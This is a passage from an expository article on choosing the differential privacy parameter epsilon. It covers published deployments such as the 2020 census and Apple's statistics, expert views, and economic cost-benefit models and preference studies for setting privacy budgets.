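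The three authors attribute the difficulty partly to uncertainty about what is best for society and partly to uncertainty about what a large ε does. Suppose a custodian wants to know how many people in a database floss regularly. It could publish every person's name and flossing habits, or only the exact total. Both have an infinite ε, although the first reveals far more. Very large finite values can hide this kind of difference too. A custodian can add a little noise to each record and publish all the records, or add a little noise to the total and publish only that, and report the same ε for both.

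Their remedy was a public "Epsilon Registry", in which organisations would disclose ε together with the other choices that determine what it means. Engineers could learn from each other's decisions. Customers and critics could compare firms, which would put pressure on those with weak protection. The paper's subtitle is *Expose your Epsilons!*

For some years the nearest thing to a registry was *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, which the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines keeps on his blog, *Ted is writing things*. Its main part includes only projects that have published both their privacy parameters and their unit of privacy. In spring 2024 the start-up Oblivious began a prototype registry, which it later developed with OpenDP, an open-source software project led from Harvard. OpenDP now hosts the registry, which had over 30 entries in December 2025. That month, *A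 Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025) proposed that NIST host a registry through a public working group.

Practitioners have struggled to develop good practice because they see so little of what others choose, which is the reason OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* gives for creating the registry. Altman and colleagues observe that engineers already treat the few published values as benchmarks. They expect a registry to encourage stronger protection, since organisations will see how they compare. A registry could also encourage weaker protection, because an engineer who finds 19.61 in a list can cite it as a precedent without mentioning the redistricting target or the tribal areas that explain how the Bureau arrived at it.

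### Why the published values are hard to compare

Five well-known deployments, in order of their published ε, show the problem:

| Deployment | ε | δ | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, a Google language model (2025) | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | One training sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Google's COVID-19 mobility reports (2020) | 2.64 | 0 | One person's data for one day |
| Google's keyboard, next-word prediction in Spanish (2022) | 8.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ | All the data from one user's device |
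| Apple's usage statistics (2017) | 14 | 0 | One device's data for one day |
| US census redistricting file (2021) | 19.61 | 10⁻¹⁰ | One person's record and one housing unit's |

The ranking of these systems changes when one compares what their guarantees imply for a whole person. By the stated guarantees, VaultGemma appears to offer the strongest protection and the census the weakest. For a whole person, adding the daily values gives an ε of about 79 for a month of the mobility reports and 420 for a month of Apple's statistics. These totals are upper limits, and someone who contributed data on only a few days is better protected. The keyboard model stays at 8.9, because its guarantee already covers everything a user's device contributed to the training.

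The conversion is harder for VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its guarantee of ε = 2 applies to one sequence, which holds roughly 750 words. If a private fact appears in a single sequence, the guarantee limits how much it can influence the model. If the same fact appears in many, the model may well learn it. Applying the definition k times extends the guarantee to a person whose writing fills k sequences. This raises ε to 2k, and δ grows much faster because each step multiplies the previous δ by e² and then adds the original δ. For ten sequences, ε is 20 and δ is almost 1%. For thirteen, or about 10,000 words, δ exceeds 1 and the guarantee becomes meaningless. Finer accounting would give a better figure, but ε = 2 still would not describe the protection for someone who has written a long blog.

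Google also tested whether VaultGemma had memorised its training data. It gave the model the first 50 tokens of passages from that data and found no sign that the model could reproduce the text that followed. This is reassuring about verbatim copying, but the test did not check whether the model repeats facts in other words.

The deployments also differ in whom they protect people from. Apple uses the local model of differential privacy, in which each device adds noise before sending anything, so Apple never receives the true answer. The Census Bureau holds the true answers and adds noise only to what it publishes. A respondent therefore must trust the Bureau's staff and computer security, whatever the value of ε.

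NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226, 2025) arranges what an evaluator should check as a pyramid. ε and the unit of privacy are at the top and have to be read together. The middle covers matters such as whether the algorithm is correct and whom people must trust, and the base covers security, access control and how the custodian collects the data. Each layer depends on the ones beneath it, so a small ε gives little protection if the software has a bug or an intruder can copy the raw file. The guidelines leave the acceptable value of ε to whoever is responsible for the deployment.

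### Are large values worth having?

Many critics say a large ε defeats the purpose of differential privacy. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024), which attacks the Census Bureau's whole programme, quotes Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, on Apple's ε of 14 per day: "Anything much bigger than one is not a very reassuring guarantee." He called such a value "relatively pointless". Even at ε = 7, half Apple's daily value, an attacker who is 10% sure of something about a person can become more than 99% sure.

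That last example comes from Desfontaines's *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, which nevertheless defends large values of ε in some circumstances. Desfontaines imagines a model that predicts how long patients will stay in hospital and needs ε = 42 to be useful. He would first look for tighter accounting, which for a complicated algorithm might reduce the reported ε to 21 without changing the model. When he adopted a tighter conversion formula for his own list of deployments, some of the published values fell.

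Next he would work out what the guarantee means for smaller pieces of data. In his example, a single diagnosis has ε = 2 and a single hospital visit has ε = 7. Three quarters of the patients made only one visit, so their total ε is also 7, and another 15% made two, so theirs is 14. Facebook published a similar analysis for a large dataset on shared web links, which started from single interactions and calculated each user's guarantee from how many they had made. The Census Bureau did something similar for individual characteristics. In the hospital example, the finer figures also show that the least protected patients are the remaining 10%, who made the most visits and probably have the most to hide.

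Desfontaines would then hire experts to attack the model, because a realistic attacker may learn much less than the worst case that ε describes. The Census Bureau used simulated attacks to decide whether to adopt differential privacy and to choose the final settings, and LinkedIn has used one to set the parameters for statistics on its posts. However, a failed attack doesn't rule out that a cleverer one could succeed later, a worry that differential privacy was supposed to remove. At ε = 21, the formal guarantee allows an attacker's odds to increase by a factor of more than a billion, so in practice confidence in the system rests almost entirely on the attacks.

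His last argument is that an organisation that rejects a large ε rarely keeps the data to itself and usually turns to an older method such as k-anonymity, which has no finite ε. John Abowd, formerly the Bureau's chief scientist, told Desfontaines that an agency should first get from an infinite privacy loss to a finite one and can then work on lowering it. The record of the older methods supports them. Bureau researchers reconstructed a record for each of the 308,745,538 people counted in the 2010 census from its published tables, which swapping was supposed to protect. Dwork and colleagues report that the researchers confirmed the identity of 52 million people, or 17% of the population, by linking these records to a commercial database.

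Desfontaines adds that a differentially private system is easier to repair. If someone finds a successful attack, the custodian can lower ε until the guarantee becomes meaningful again, whereas raising k from 20 to 30 will not stop someone who subtracts one table from another. But lowering ε protects people only in future releases, because nobody can recall the figures already published.

The argument from the alternative is convincing when an organisation is certain to publish anyway, as the Census Bureau was. A company deciding whether to train a model on hospital records is in a different position, because it can decline. Even for the Bureau, the argument is only a reason to prefer 19.61 to infinity. It is also a reason to prefer 12.2 or 40 to infinity, so it cannot help a committee choose between these values. Desfontaines accepts that the final step is a judgement call and asks organisations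 to discuss theirs openly.

### Experts on what a good value looks like

Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *We Need a Standard*, interviewed 12 experts from ten organisations between May and August 2024 about what a standard privacy label, similar to the nutrition label on food, should contain. Several of the experts had worked on US government deployments and others on systems in industry.

The experts gave acceptable values of ε ranging from 0.001 to 20, and five of them said that values of 4 or below were common or ideal. One called anything above 10 "basically no privacy". Another thought that anything above 1 or 2 was too high for simple data but that 20 might be acceptable for data with many characteristics per person. The first of these two experts would reject the ε of 17.14 for people in the census file, while the second might accept it.

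The suggestions for δ differed even more. One expert recommended 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ and another 1/√n, where n is the number of people in the file. For a file of 10,000 people, 1/√n is 0.01, which would allow a custodian to publish the complete records of a hundred people picked at random. Experts with years of experience can evidently recommend settings that allow serious harm, so polling them is a poor substitute for working out what a setting permits.

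The experts agreed much more about what to disclose than about which values to use. They all wanted the privacy parameters on the label. Seven said that people often overlook the unit of privacy, and one of them said that if the general public understood only one technical fact, it should be this one. If the label had to state the unit, a company that advertises protection for each user would have to disclose when it means each device. One expert wanted the label to distinguish the total budget from the smaller budgets for particular characteristics, which matters for the block-level figures in the census.

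Some experts worried that displaying ε prominently would do harm, because people find numbers easy to compare and may draw the wrong conclusion from two values of ε that cover different things. One complained that discussions of differential privacy had come to focus on ε and neglect everything else. Dibia and colleagues propose a label with two layers, a short summary for the public and technical details for specialists, and ten of the 12 experts favoured it. The experts disagreed about whether the public layer should say how accurate the data are. Two considered this very important for the public, and three did not think it important. One of the two in favour also feared that organisations would use the accuracy figures to persuade people to give up more privacy.

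## Can the best level be calculated from costs and benefits?

For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau could test each ε against an accuracy target but had no matching test for privacy. Economists and computer scientists have tried to fill this gap by assigning a value to privacy loss. Once accuracy and privacy loss both have a value, the best ε is the point where a little more accuracy stops being worth the extra privacy loss. The proposals differ over whose gains and losses count and whether people are paid for the privacy they lose.

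### Buying privacy loss from individuals

*Selling Privacy at Auction* (Ghosh and Roth, 2011) starts with a single buyer, a researcher who wants to know how many of a hospital's patients have an embarrassing condition. The hospital already has their records, so patients cannot lie about their health. But only the patient knows the lowest payment they would accept for a given loss of privacy, and they may exaggerate it. The researcher must pay each patient whose record she uses at least their true minimum.

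Buying data only from the patients who ask for the least money could bias the count, because those patients may be mostly healthy. Ghosh and Roth prove that an accurate method has to involve nearly everyone. With 1,000 patients, at least 900 must accept an ε of at least 0.01 for the estimate to fall within 25 of the true count two times in three. A small random sample doesn't avoid this, because everyone who might have been drawn loses some privacy.

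Their auction buys that same amount of privacy loss. The researcher asks all 1,000 patients to name a price, buys from the 900 who ask for the least, and pays each what the 901st asked. She counts the cases among the 900, adds 50 as a guess for the missing 100, and adds Laplace noise. The guess is wrong by at most 50, however unusual the missing patients are, and the final figure is within 160 of the true count two times in three. Nobody gains by exaggerating, because a patient's price determines only whether she sells, not how much she receives. If the 901st patient asked for $2, the data cost $1,800.

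A researcher with a fixed budget buys data from as many patients as she can afford. In this auction, ε rises with the number of sellers, so she ends up with the largest ε her budget allows. Abowd and colleagues apply the same method to the Hispanic share of a census block's population. To estimate that share to within 5 percentage points 95% of the time in a block of 100 people, the buyer needs data from 99 of them at an ε of about 0.7. The price therefore depends on someone extremely averse to privacy loss.

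The prices patients ask for can also reveal medical facts. If Alice visits an oncologist and then asks for far more money than before, an observer can guess why. Ghosh and Roth prove that if patients may ask for any amount, no auction can produce a useful estimate while protecting both the prices and the medical facts. A useful estimate requires some minimum privacy loss, so if every patient demanded a fortune, the researcher would have to pay a fortune, and a total payment of $1,800 would be impossible. But under differential privacy, an outcome that is impossible for one set of inputs is impossible for all of them. The researcher could therefore never pay $1,800, whatever the patients asked for, and the same argument rules out every other finite sum. Capping the prices avoids this result, but patients who want more than the cap will stay away, and the bias returns.

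### A budget and an accuracy target

Hsu and colleagues replace the auction with an estimate of what participation could cost. Let E be the amount a person expects to lose from certain bad events even if she stays out of a study, which is the chance of each event multiplied by the harm. Taking part raises this expected cost to at most e^ε × E, so a payment of (e^ε − 1) × E covers the worst case. With N participants and a budget B, the study is affordable if

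(e^ε − 1) × E × N ≤ B.

The study must also be accurate enough, which sets a minimum for N and for ε. A smaller ε makes each participant cheaper but adds noise, which the researcher can offset by recruiting more people.

In their main example, a researcher has $30,000 and wants to estimate a proportion to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Hsu and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 participants at ε = 0.0083 are enough, and that the budget can compensate them all if E is at most about $182. Smokers might fear that their health insurer will find out that they smoke and charge them an extra $1,274, the average difference in premiums. If they think this has a 20% chance of happening even if they don't participate, E is $254.80, and no combination of N and ε meets both the accuracy target and the budget. For a study of film ratings, Hsu and colleagues assume a 1 in 10,000 chance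 of exposure and value the harm at $2,500, the minimum damages under a US law on video rental records. E is then 25 cents, and compensating all 20,000 participants costs about $40.

The conclusion that the study of smokers is unaffordable rests on crude statistical bounds. Hsu and colleagues warn that these bounds may call for unrealistically many participants, and a standard calculation (not theirs) confirms this. With 2,000 randomly chosen people at ε = 0.05, the estimate falls within 5 percentage points of the true value about 99% of the time, and the payments total about $26,000, which is within the study's budget.

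The film study has the opposite problem, because the two conditions rule out too little. With 20,000 participants, every ε from 0.0083 to nearly 2 satisfies both. Hsu and colleagues explain that smaller values favour the participants and larger ones favour the analyst, but their model has no rule for choosing a value within this range.

Hsu and colleagues also find that privacy can save money. Without noise, the film study would need only about 115 people. But if exact publication exposed one participant in 500, and each participant received one five-hundredth of the $2,500, or $5, the payments would total $575, compared with $40 for the study with noise. They call this model of an unprotected study very crude, and the saving depends heavily on the guess of one in 500.

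They acknowledge that E can't be estimated with full rigor, because people judge uncertain risks badly. Their formula also lets the cost rise without limit as ε grows, although nobody can lose more than the cost of having all her data published. They assume that some authority has already decided that the study will go ahead, so the budget doesn't account for harm to people outside the study.

Where a custodian already holds the data, Hsu and colleagues replace the budget with a limit on the harm to each person. For students who fear exposure of their grades, they set E at $12.50 and allow at most $10 of added expected cost, which limits ε to about 0.59. This case is closer to that of a statistical agency, but someone still has to choose the limit on harm.

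### Adding up everyone's gains and losses

An agency that runs a compulsory census cannot bargain with each respondent, so Abowd and Schmutte add up the gains and losses of the whole population.

Their model combines a frontier with a set of preferences. They measure accuracy, I, as minus the expected squared error, so that a higher I is better. With Laplace noise, the frontier has the form

I = −A/ε²,

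where A depends on which statistics the agency publishes and how it adds the noise. For a single count, A is 2. The slope of this curve, which economists call the marginal rate of transformation, is 2A/ε³.

On the other side, each person i has a utility of

−kᵢε + aᵢ + bᵢI.

The number kᵢ is how much she minds a unit of privacy loss, bᵢ is how much she values a unit of accuracy, and aᵢ is a constant that does not affect the choice. Either kᵢ or bᵢ can be zero, so the model allows for people who care only about privacy and others who care only about accuracy.

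Abowd and Schmutte take the privacy term from Ghosh and Roth. This term uses ε in place of e^ε − 1, which is nearly the same when ε is small. For the accuracy term, they suppose that each person's wealth depends on the published statistics. Random errors don't change a person's average wealth, but they make it less certain. A person who dislikes risk loses utility roughly in proportion to the variance, which is the expected squared error.

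The social welfare function is the plain sum of these utilities, as utilitarians propose. One more unit of privacy loss costs society the sum of all the kᵢ, and the accuracy it buys is worth the slope multiplied by the sum of all the bᵢ. At the best point the two are equal:

2A/ε³ = (sum of kᵢ)/(sum of bᵢ).

The right-hand side is society's willingness to accept privacy loss, meaning the gain in accuracy that would exactly offset one more unit of that loss.

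Suppose the diabetes register covers 1,000 residents, each of whom would lose $1 per unit of ε, and each unit of squared error costs the local health service $250. The rule gives ε³ = 4 × 250/1,000, so ε is 1. Raising ε from 0.9 to 1 costs the residents $100 and saves the health service $117, but raising it again to 1.1 costs the residents another $100 and saves only $87.

The best ε depends on a cube root, so rough estimates may be good enough when nobody knows the costs precisely. If the residents' privacy costs were twice as high, the best ε would fall by only about a fifth. The costs would have to be eight times as high to halve it.

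The sum doesn't depend on how the losses are spread, so the best ε is the same whether 1,000 residents lose $1 each or one resident loses $1,000 and the others lose nothing. In Ghosh and Roth's auction, the resident who loses $1,000 would either receive her price or stay out. In Abowd and Schmutte's model, she receives nothing, and the gains to others count as enough to justify her loss.

### The school-funding example

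Abowd and Schmutte apply the rule to Title I, a US programme that gives school districts money for disadvantaged pupils. In their simplified version, the Department of Education calculates each district's grant by multiplying its number of eligible children by a spending figure for the state. The Census Bureau adds Laplace noise to the counts of children it supplies, so some districts receive too much and others too little.

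There are about 13,000 districts. They do not overlap, so each count can use the full ε, and the total expected squared error is 2 × 13,000/ε². The marginal rate of transformation is therefore 52,000/ε³.

For the privacy cost, Abowd and Schmutte use $1,400 per child, a rounded Department of Justice estimate of what identity theft costs a victim who loses money. There are about 46 million school-age children. The planner's dislike of misallocation grows with the square of the dollars that go to the wrong place, and the average squared spending figure is about 20 million, which corresponds to roughly $4,500 per eligible child. Finally, η (eta) is the weight on privacy relative to accuracy. The willingness to accept privacy loss is

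η × 46 million × 1,400/20 million = 3,220 × η.

Setting this equal to 52,000/ε³ gives ε = 2.52 × η^(−1/3). Abowd and Schmutte report the results for three values of ε. The table's last column and the weight in its bottom row follow from the same formulas but are not in their paper.

| Weight on privacy, η | ε | Typical error in a district's funding | The same error per pupil | Typical error in a district's count |
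|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.52 | $2,509 | $0.70 | 0.6 children |
| 0.15 | 4.74 | $1,334 | $0.38 | 0.3 children |
| About 16,000 | 0.1 | About $63,000 | $18 | 14 children |

They describe η = 1 as valuing privacy and accuracy symmetrically. The value 0.15 is the ratio of school-age children to the rest of the population, which they offer as a possible weight because misallocation affects everyone. They include ε = 0.1 because privacy advocates usually recommend values below 1 and much closer to zero. The resulting error is $18 per pupil, about the cost of a week of school lunches.

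### How sturdy is the answer?

Anyone who accepts the rest of the calculation but prefers ε = 0.1 has to give privacy about 16,000 times the weight that Abowd and Schmutte call symmetric. This could mean that the advocates of small values are extreme or that the inputs are wrong. The recalculations below use Abowd and Schmutte's formulas but change the inputs one at a time, so the results are not their findings.

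| Change to the calculation, with η = 1 | Best ε | Typical error in a district's funding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.52 | $2,509 |
| Privacy cost grows with e^ε − 1 instead of ε | 1.5 | $4,200 |
| Each child has a 1% chance of identity theft | 11.7 | $540 |
| Both of these changes | 3.6 | $1,800 |
| Money in cents instead of dollars | 11.7 | $540 |
| Money in thousands of dollars | 0.25 | $25,000 |
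| Misallocation in dollars instead of squared dollars | 0.03 | $210,000 |

The linear privacy cost is a good approximation only when ε is small, and Ghosh and Roth consider only values below 1. At ε = 2.52, e^ε − 1 is 11.4, so the linear formula understates the worst-case cost by a factor of more than four. Using the exact expression lowers the best ε to about 1.5.

The $1,400 is also doubtful because Abowd and Schmutte use the full harm of identity theft, as though every child were certain to become a victim. In the derivation, kᵢ is the loss a person expects from bad events when the agency does not use her record, like E in the model of Hsu and colleagues, so the harm should be multiplied by its probability. If that probability were 1%, the figure would be $14 and the best ε would be 11.7. Identity theft is also an odd harm to choose, because the file in the example contains only each child's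 district and whether she counts as disadvantaged. A leak would reveal that a family is poor, which may matter a great deal to the family but would be of little use to an identity thief.

The most serious difficulty is that the best ε depends on the unit of money. Abowd and Schmutte measure privacy loss in dollars and misallocation in squared dollars. Switching to cents multiplies the first by 100 and the second by 10,000. Accuracy then counts a hundred times more relative to privacy, and the best ε rises from 2.52 to 11.7, although nothing about the children or the schools has changed. Counting in thousands of dollars gives a best ε of 0.25. A weight of η = 1 sets an exchange rate between a dollar and a squared dollar that depends on the unit, so it is not neutral between privacy and accuracy.

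One fix is to measure both privacy loss and misallocation in dollars. Suppose that every dollar sent to the wrong district costs society one dollar. At $1,400 per child, each unit of ε costs $64 billion, while the total misallocation is about $58 million divided by ε. The best ε is then 0.03, which makes a typical district's count wrong by 47 children. With a 1% chance of identity theft, the best ε is 0.3.

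A good reason to square the errors is that one large error may do more damage than many small ones. But someone has to decide how bad a particular error is. If giving a district $10,000 too much or too little is as bad as losing $1,000, each squared dollar of error counts as a loss of a thousandth of a cent, and the best ε is about 0.05. It is much easier for a legislator to have a sensible discussion about whether $1,000 is the right figure than about whether η should be 1.

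The cube root reduces the effect of errors in the estimates, so an error of a factor of two matters little. But the estimates in this example are uncertain by factors of a hundred or a thousand or more, enough to move the best ε from values that almost any expert would call private to values that many would reject.

### What the authors leave open

Abowd and Schmutte present the school example as a simple illustration and acknowledge its limits. They find almost no evidence on the social value of public statistics, and even less on the value of making them more accurate. Their model leaves out errors from sources other than privacy protection. It is also static, although the Census Bureau opens individual census records after 72 years, which suggests that the cost of privacy loss declines over time.

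A cost proportional to ε is based on the worst-case privacy loss for each person, which Abowd and Schmutte acknowledge may differ from the actual loss. The cost may still be too low, because the link they use between ε and what an attacker learns about a person holds only if people's records are statistically independent. Siblings usually have the same eligibility for Title I, so figures that reveal something about one child also reveal something about the other.

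The agency also needs to know its frontier between privacy and accuracy. The frontier is easy to work out when the agency only adds Laplace noise and much harder when it edits the results afterwards, as the early trials for the 2020 census showed. Abowd and Schmutte think the agency should choose the list of statistics, the data it collects and ε together.

An agency can sometimes improve both privacy and accuracy without deciding how much each is worth. The Census Bureau adds privacy protection to the tables it makes from its survey of businesses before the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses them to calculate the national accounts. Abowd and Schmutte propose that the two agencies share the confidential figures and protect only the finished accounts. The accounts would then be more accurate and the businesses better protected.

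### Better methods and reported preferences

Later work has studied both halves of the model. *Information Design for Differential Privacy* (Schmutte and Yoder, 2022) holds ε fixed and looks for the method that is most useful to people who make decisions from the statistics. In its example, a school district plans its first-year classes using a published figure on children under four. The figure covers 100 households, each with up to two such children. If the district relied only on what it already knows about typical households, its expected squared error would be about 15. A figure with standard noise at ε = 1 reduces this error to 5.09. The best possible method at the same ε reduces it to 3.78, which is 26% lower than with standard noise.

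Changing only the shape of the noise lowers the error by 3%, to 4.95. The rest of the improvement comes from letting the random output depend on the whole file, including how many households have one child and how many have two, even though the district cares only about the total. But for a simple count of households with young children, Schmutte and Yoder prove that adding noise to the count is already optimal if users have no prior reason to tell one household from another. The counts in the Title I example are of this kind, but sums of incomes are not, so an agency that publishes such sums may be below the frontier without knowing it.

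A more accurate method also changes the best ε. If a new method reduced the squared error by 26% at every ε, then under Abowd and Schmutte's rule, the agency would lower ε by about 9%, and the squared error would still fall by about 9%. Data subjects would gain privacy and data users would gain accuracy, whereas leaving ε unchanged would give the whole improvement to data users.

In *Choosing Epsilon for Privacy as a Service*, Krehbiel (2019) has people report what privacy is worth to them instead of estimating it. She considers a company that already holds its customers' data and charges them for privacy. AT&T did this in Austin, where it sold internet access for $70 a month, or $99 without advertising based on browsing history. Each customer reports how much she values privacy, and the company reports what lost accuracy costs it. A formula then gives the amount of noise that maximizes the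 customers' total value minus the company's cost.

Customers would normally understate how much they value privacy and let others pay for the shared protection. Krehbiel prevents this with a tax from the theory of public goods, which charges each customer for the effect of their report on everyone else and makes honest reporting their best policy. With 10,000 customers whose individual values equal the company's cost per unit of noise, Krehbiel's formulas give an overall ε of about 0.28. If everyone valued privacy four times as much, ε would be half that. These numbers depend on a logarithmic form for the value of privacy, which Krehbiel chose partly for convenience.

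The formula has to use people's reports, which may be as sensitive as their data, so Krehbiel's market has the same problem as the auction. She proves that under the usual definition of differential privacy, a market of this kind that never runs a deficit can never pay the company anything. She therefore weakens the definition, so that the strength of the guarantee depends on the ε the market sets for the data at hand, and requires the market to break even only on average.

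Her customers pay to keep their privacy, whereas Ghosh and Roth's patients receive money for giving it up. Who holds the right to control the data at the start can determine the outcome. Abowd and colleagues proved that a private seller of statistics provides too little accuracy, but they expect too little privacy if companies may use their customers' data freely. A cost–benefit calculation therefore requires first deciding who holds that right.

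### Working backwards from a decision

The rule can also be used in reverse, to find the weights on privacy and accuracy that would justify a chosen ε. Abowd and Schmutte interpret past decisions this way. In 2000 and 2010, the Census Bureau published the exact population of every block, so for redistricting it acted as if only accuracy mattered. But it gave privacy some weight in the race data that help to enforce the Voting Rights Act.

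Comparing two decisions avoids the problem with the unit of money. Moving from ε = 2.52 to ε = 0.1 multiplies the implied weight on privacy by 16,000 whether one counts in dollars or cents. A committee could use such comparisons to check whether it treats similar datasets alike, even if it does not know the right weight. Bailie notes that several theoretical methods for choosing ε exist, and asks for more examples of agencies applying a rigorous one to real publications.

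These comparisons still depend on how privacy cost rises with ε, especially when ε is large. For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau raised ε from 12.2 to 19.61. Under the simple formulas of the school example, the implied weight on accuracy relative to privacy would have grown about fourfold if privacy cost is proportional to ε, and nearly 7,000-fold if it is proportional to e^ε − 1. The Bureau used a different kind of noise and changed its algorithm between the two versions, so neither figure describes the committee's actual priorities. But to judge how far it had shifted towards accuracy, a committee would first have to decide which cost curve it believed.

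## Can the demand for privacy and for accuracy be measured?

Under Abowd and Schmutte's rule, an agency can calculate the best ε once it knows how much people value privacy and accuracy. In their school-funding example, they had only rough guesses for both. Other researchers have tried to measure what people want by asking them, paying them or watching their choices. Far more of this work concerns privacy than accuracy.

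### How much people want for their privacy

People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) tested whether this also holds for privacy. At a shopping mall near Pittsburgh, research assistants offered 349 women a gift card for filling in a short survey, either an anonymous $10 card or a $12 card whose purchases the researchers could link to the shopper's name. Some women received one card and could swap it for the other, while others chose between the two.

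| How the assistants offered the cards | Share who ended up with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Gave the $10 card, allowed a swap | 52.1% |
| Free choice, $10 card described first | 42.2% |
| Free choice, $12 card described first | 26.7% |
| Gave the $12 card, allowed a swap | 9.7% |

Anonymity cost $2 in every row. A researcher who handed out the anonymous card would conclude that half the shoppers valued anonymity at $2 or more, while one who handed out the $12 card would conclude that a tenth did. The shoppers evidently understood the offer, because 95.7% of a separate group chose an anonymous $12 card over an identified $10 one. The order of description had only a marginally significant effect, but the effect of the starting card was far too large to be due to chance. Inertia may explain some of the starting card's effect, although both kinds of card were within reach and swapping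 took seconds.

Acquisti and colleagues suggest that people who feel they have little privacy may put a low price on it, sell it more readily and then feel they have even less. If an agency set ε from such prices, its own history of weak protection could make people's privacy seem less valuable and so appear to justify continuing that weak protection.

People also differ widely in how much they value privacy, which an average price doesn't show. Lin (2021) separates a person's taste for privacy from the money she expects to lose if a firm learns something about her. The taste alone is worth an average of $0.14 to $2.37 per demographic fact, but for the people who care most, it is often worth more than the firm would gain from their data. Hsu and colleagues, like Abowd and Schmutte, count only the harm from bad events such as a higher insurance premium, so their formulas would leave this taste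 out. A few people with very strong tastes can also outweigh a large indifferent majority in the welfare rule's sum.

The choice of sample therefore matters. The Technology Policy Institute's *Privacy Preferences Differ by Gender and Age, But Not by Income* reports that women value privacy about twice as much as men, and people over 45 about four times as much as younger people. If half the population is over 45, a survey of younger people alone would understate the average by a factor of 2.5. But the welfare rule takes a cube root, so this mistake would make ε only about 36% too high.

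But all these prices are for disclosing a fact outright. The rule requires the price of a small increase in ε, which mall shoppers have never had to consider.

### Prices and thresholds for ε

A few studies vary the strength of the guarantee. Khavkin and Toch (2023), in *Valuation of Differential Privacy Budget in Data Trade*, used conjoint analysis, in which people choose repeatedly between offers that differ in several features, and their choices are used to estimate how much each feature matters to them. The 139 participants asked for less money when the buyer added more noise. They also wanted a lower ε when a company would keep the data indefinitely for profit than when someone would keep it briefly for a non-commercial purpose.

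A larger study, *Investigating the impact of differential privacy obfuscation on users’ data disclosure decisions* (Khavkin and Toch, 2025), put such choices to 588 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The payment and the level of protection influenced their choices most, and the type of data least. Results were similar when another 146 people disclosed real data for real payments, although they accepted less money than the hypothetical choices had suggested.

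The size of the effect is harder to determine. According to the article's abstract, raising the protection by one unit cuts the payment people want by more than 60%, with smaller effects where protection is already strong. The announcement *New paper accepted to Decision Support Systems* puts the average fall in compensation at 8%. A person who wanted $10 would accept less than $4 by the first estimate and $9.20 by the second. The two figures may summarise different parts of the analysis, but they would give an agency very different prices per unit of ε.

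Weiss, Kreuter and Habernal (2023), in *To Share or Not to Share*, looked for the highest ε at which people would share their data. In November 2022 they recruited 311 people online, 87% of whom lived in the United Kingdom. About half imagined that their doctor had asked to pass their medical record to a non-profit for research. The others imagined that a non-profit wanted to use their last 30 days of instant messages to build a free language-learning app. Each person made 225 decisions about whether to share, covering nine values of ε from 0.01 to 10 and five dataset sizes. Weiss and colleagues then fitted a curve to the answers and took this limit to be the ε at which half the answers were refusals.

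| People in the dataset | Threshold for instant messages | Threshold for medical records |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | ε = 0.08 |
| 10,000 | None | ε = 0.80 |
| 100,000 | ε = 0.38 | ε = 2.18 |
| 1 million | ε = 1.58 | ε = 4.02 |
| 10 million | ε = 3.01 | ε = 5.93 |

"None" means that most answers were refusals however small ε was. Across all dataset sizes, the threshold was 2.09 for medical records and 0.17 for messages, which surprised the researchers because earlier work had found that people guard medical data more closely. They conclude that, averaged over both scenarios, a dataset of 10,000 people would need an ε of 0.31, which would most likely make a language model trained with current methods useless. The usual values of 3 to 6 would require about 10 million donors.

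The participants never saw ε, however, and nobody told them about differential privacy. They read that data misuse could occur in one out of so many cases, and the researchers had calculated that number from ε and the size of the dataset. The calculation builds on a formula for an attacker who tries to single out one person among n and starts with no idea who it is. In the worst case, the attacker succeeds with a probability of at most

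1/(1 + (n − 1) × e^(−ε)).

If n is ten times as large, ε can rise by about 2.3 without changing this probability. The ε thresholds for medical records rose by 1.4 to 1.9 with each tenfold increase above 10,000 people, so most of the pattern in the table comes from the formula. The participants were judging stated risks, and for medical records their limit was roughly 1 in 18,000 with a million people in the dataset and 1 in 27,000 with ten million.

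The same ε looks much worse with a different attacker. Suppose Jessie's neighbour already thinks there is a 50% chance that she has diabetes. At ε = 5.93, the neighbour could become 99.7% sure, whether the dataset holds a thousand people or ten million. The study does not show that people accept this risk.

The experiment also held the benefit fixed and did not tell participants that a smaller ε would make the medical research or the language app worse. The thresholds are therefore the largest ε at which people would still take part, which may be well above or below the ε they would choose if the quality of the results also affected them. The thresholds are even less useful for a compulsory census, because people who would refuse to take part cannot, and a threshold does not measure how much they mind.

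Researchers can avoid hypothetical questions by letting people experience the noise. Dekel's *Differential Privacy in Economics Experiments* adapts a standard laboratory game in which players decide how much money to put into a common pot. The experimenter announces the contributions with differentially private noise and varies the privacy loss across a range of levels, whereas earlier experiments compared only fully private contributions with fully public ones. This design can measure how much behaviour changes when ε changes slightly, which is close to what the welfare rule requires, but only for the small stakes of a game.

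### What people understand about the guarantee

Anyone who asks the public about ε has to explain it first, and people may care about risks that ε does not affect. *I need a better description* (Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles, 2021) studied both problems in two online surveys with a total of 2,424 respondents. In the first, 1,216 Americans imagined sharing either their salary with a pay-transparency initiative or their medical records with a research non-profit. They chose which of six possible leaks they would want to know more about before deciding. The researchers then told each respondent, at random, that the risk of such a leak was zero, the same as the risk of someone breaking into their bank account in the next year, or higher than that.

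| How the information might leak | Share of respondents who cared | Odds of sharing at zero risk, relative to high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Another organisation receives the data | 60% | 2.0 times |
| The organisation itself looks at them | 55% | 1.6 times |
| Hackers break in | 52% | 3.0 times |
| An analyst at the organisation sees them | 44% | 1.2 times (not significant) |
| Published graphs or charts reveal them | 41% | 1.5 times (not significant) |
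| The police obtain them with a court order | 40% | 2.1 times |

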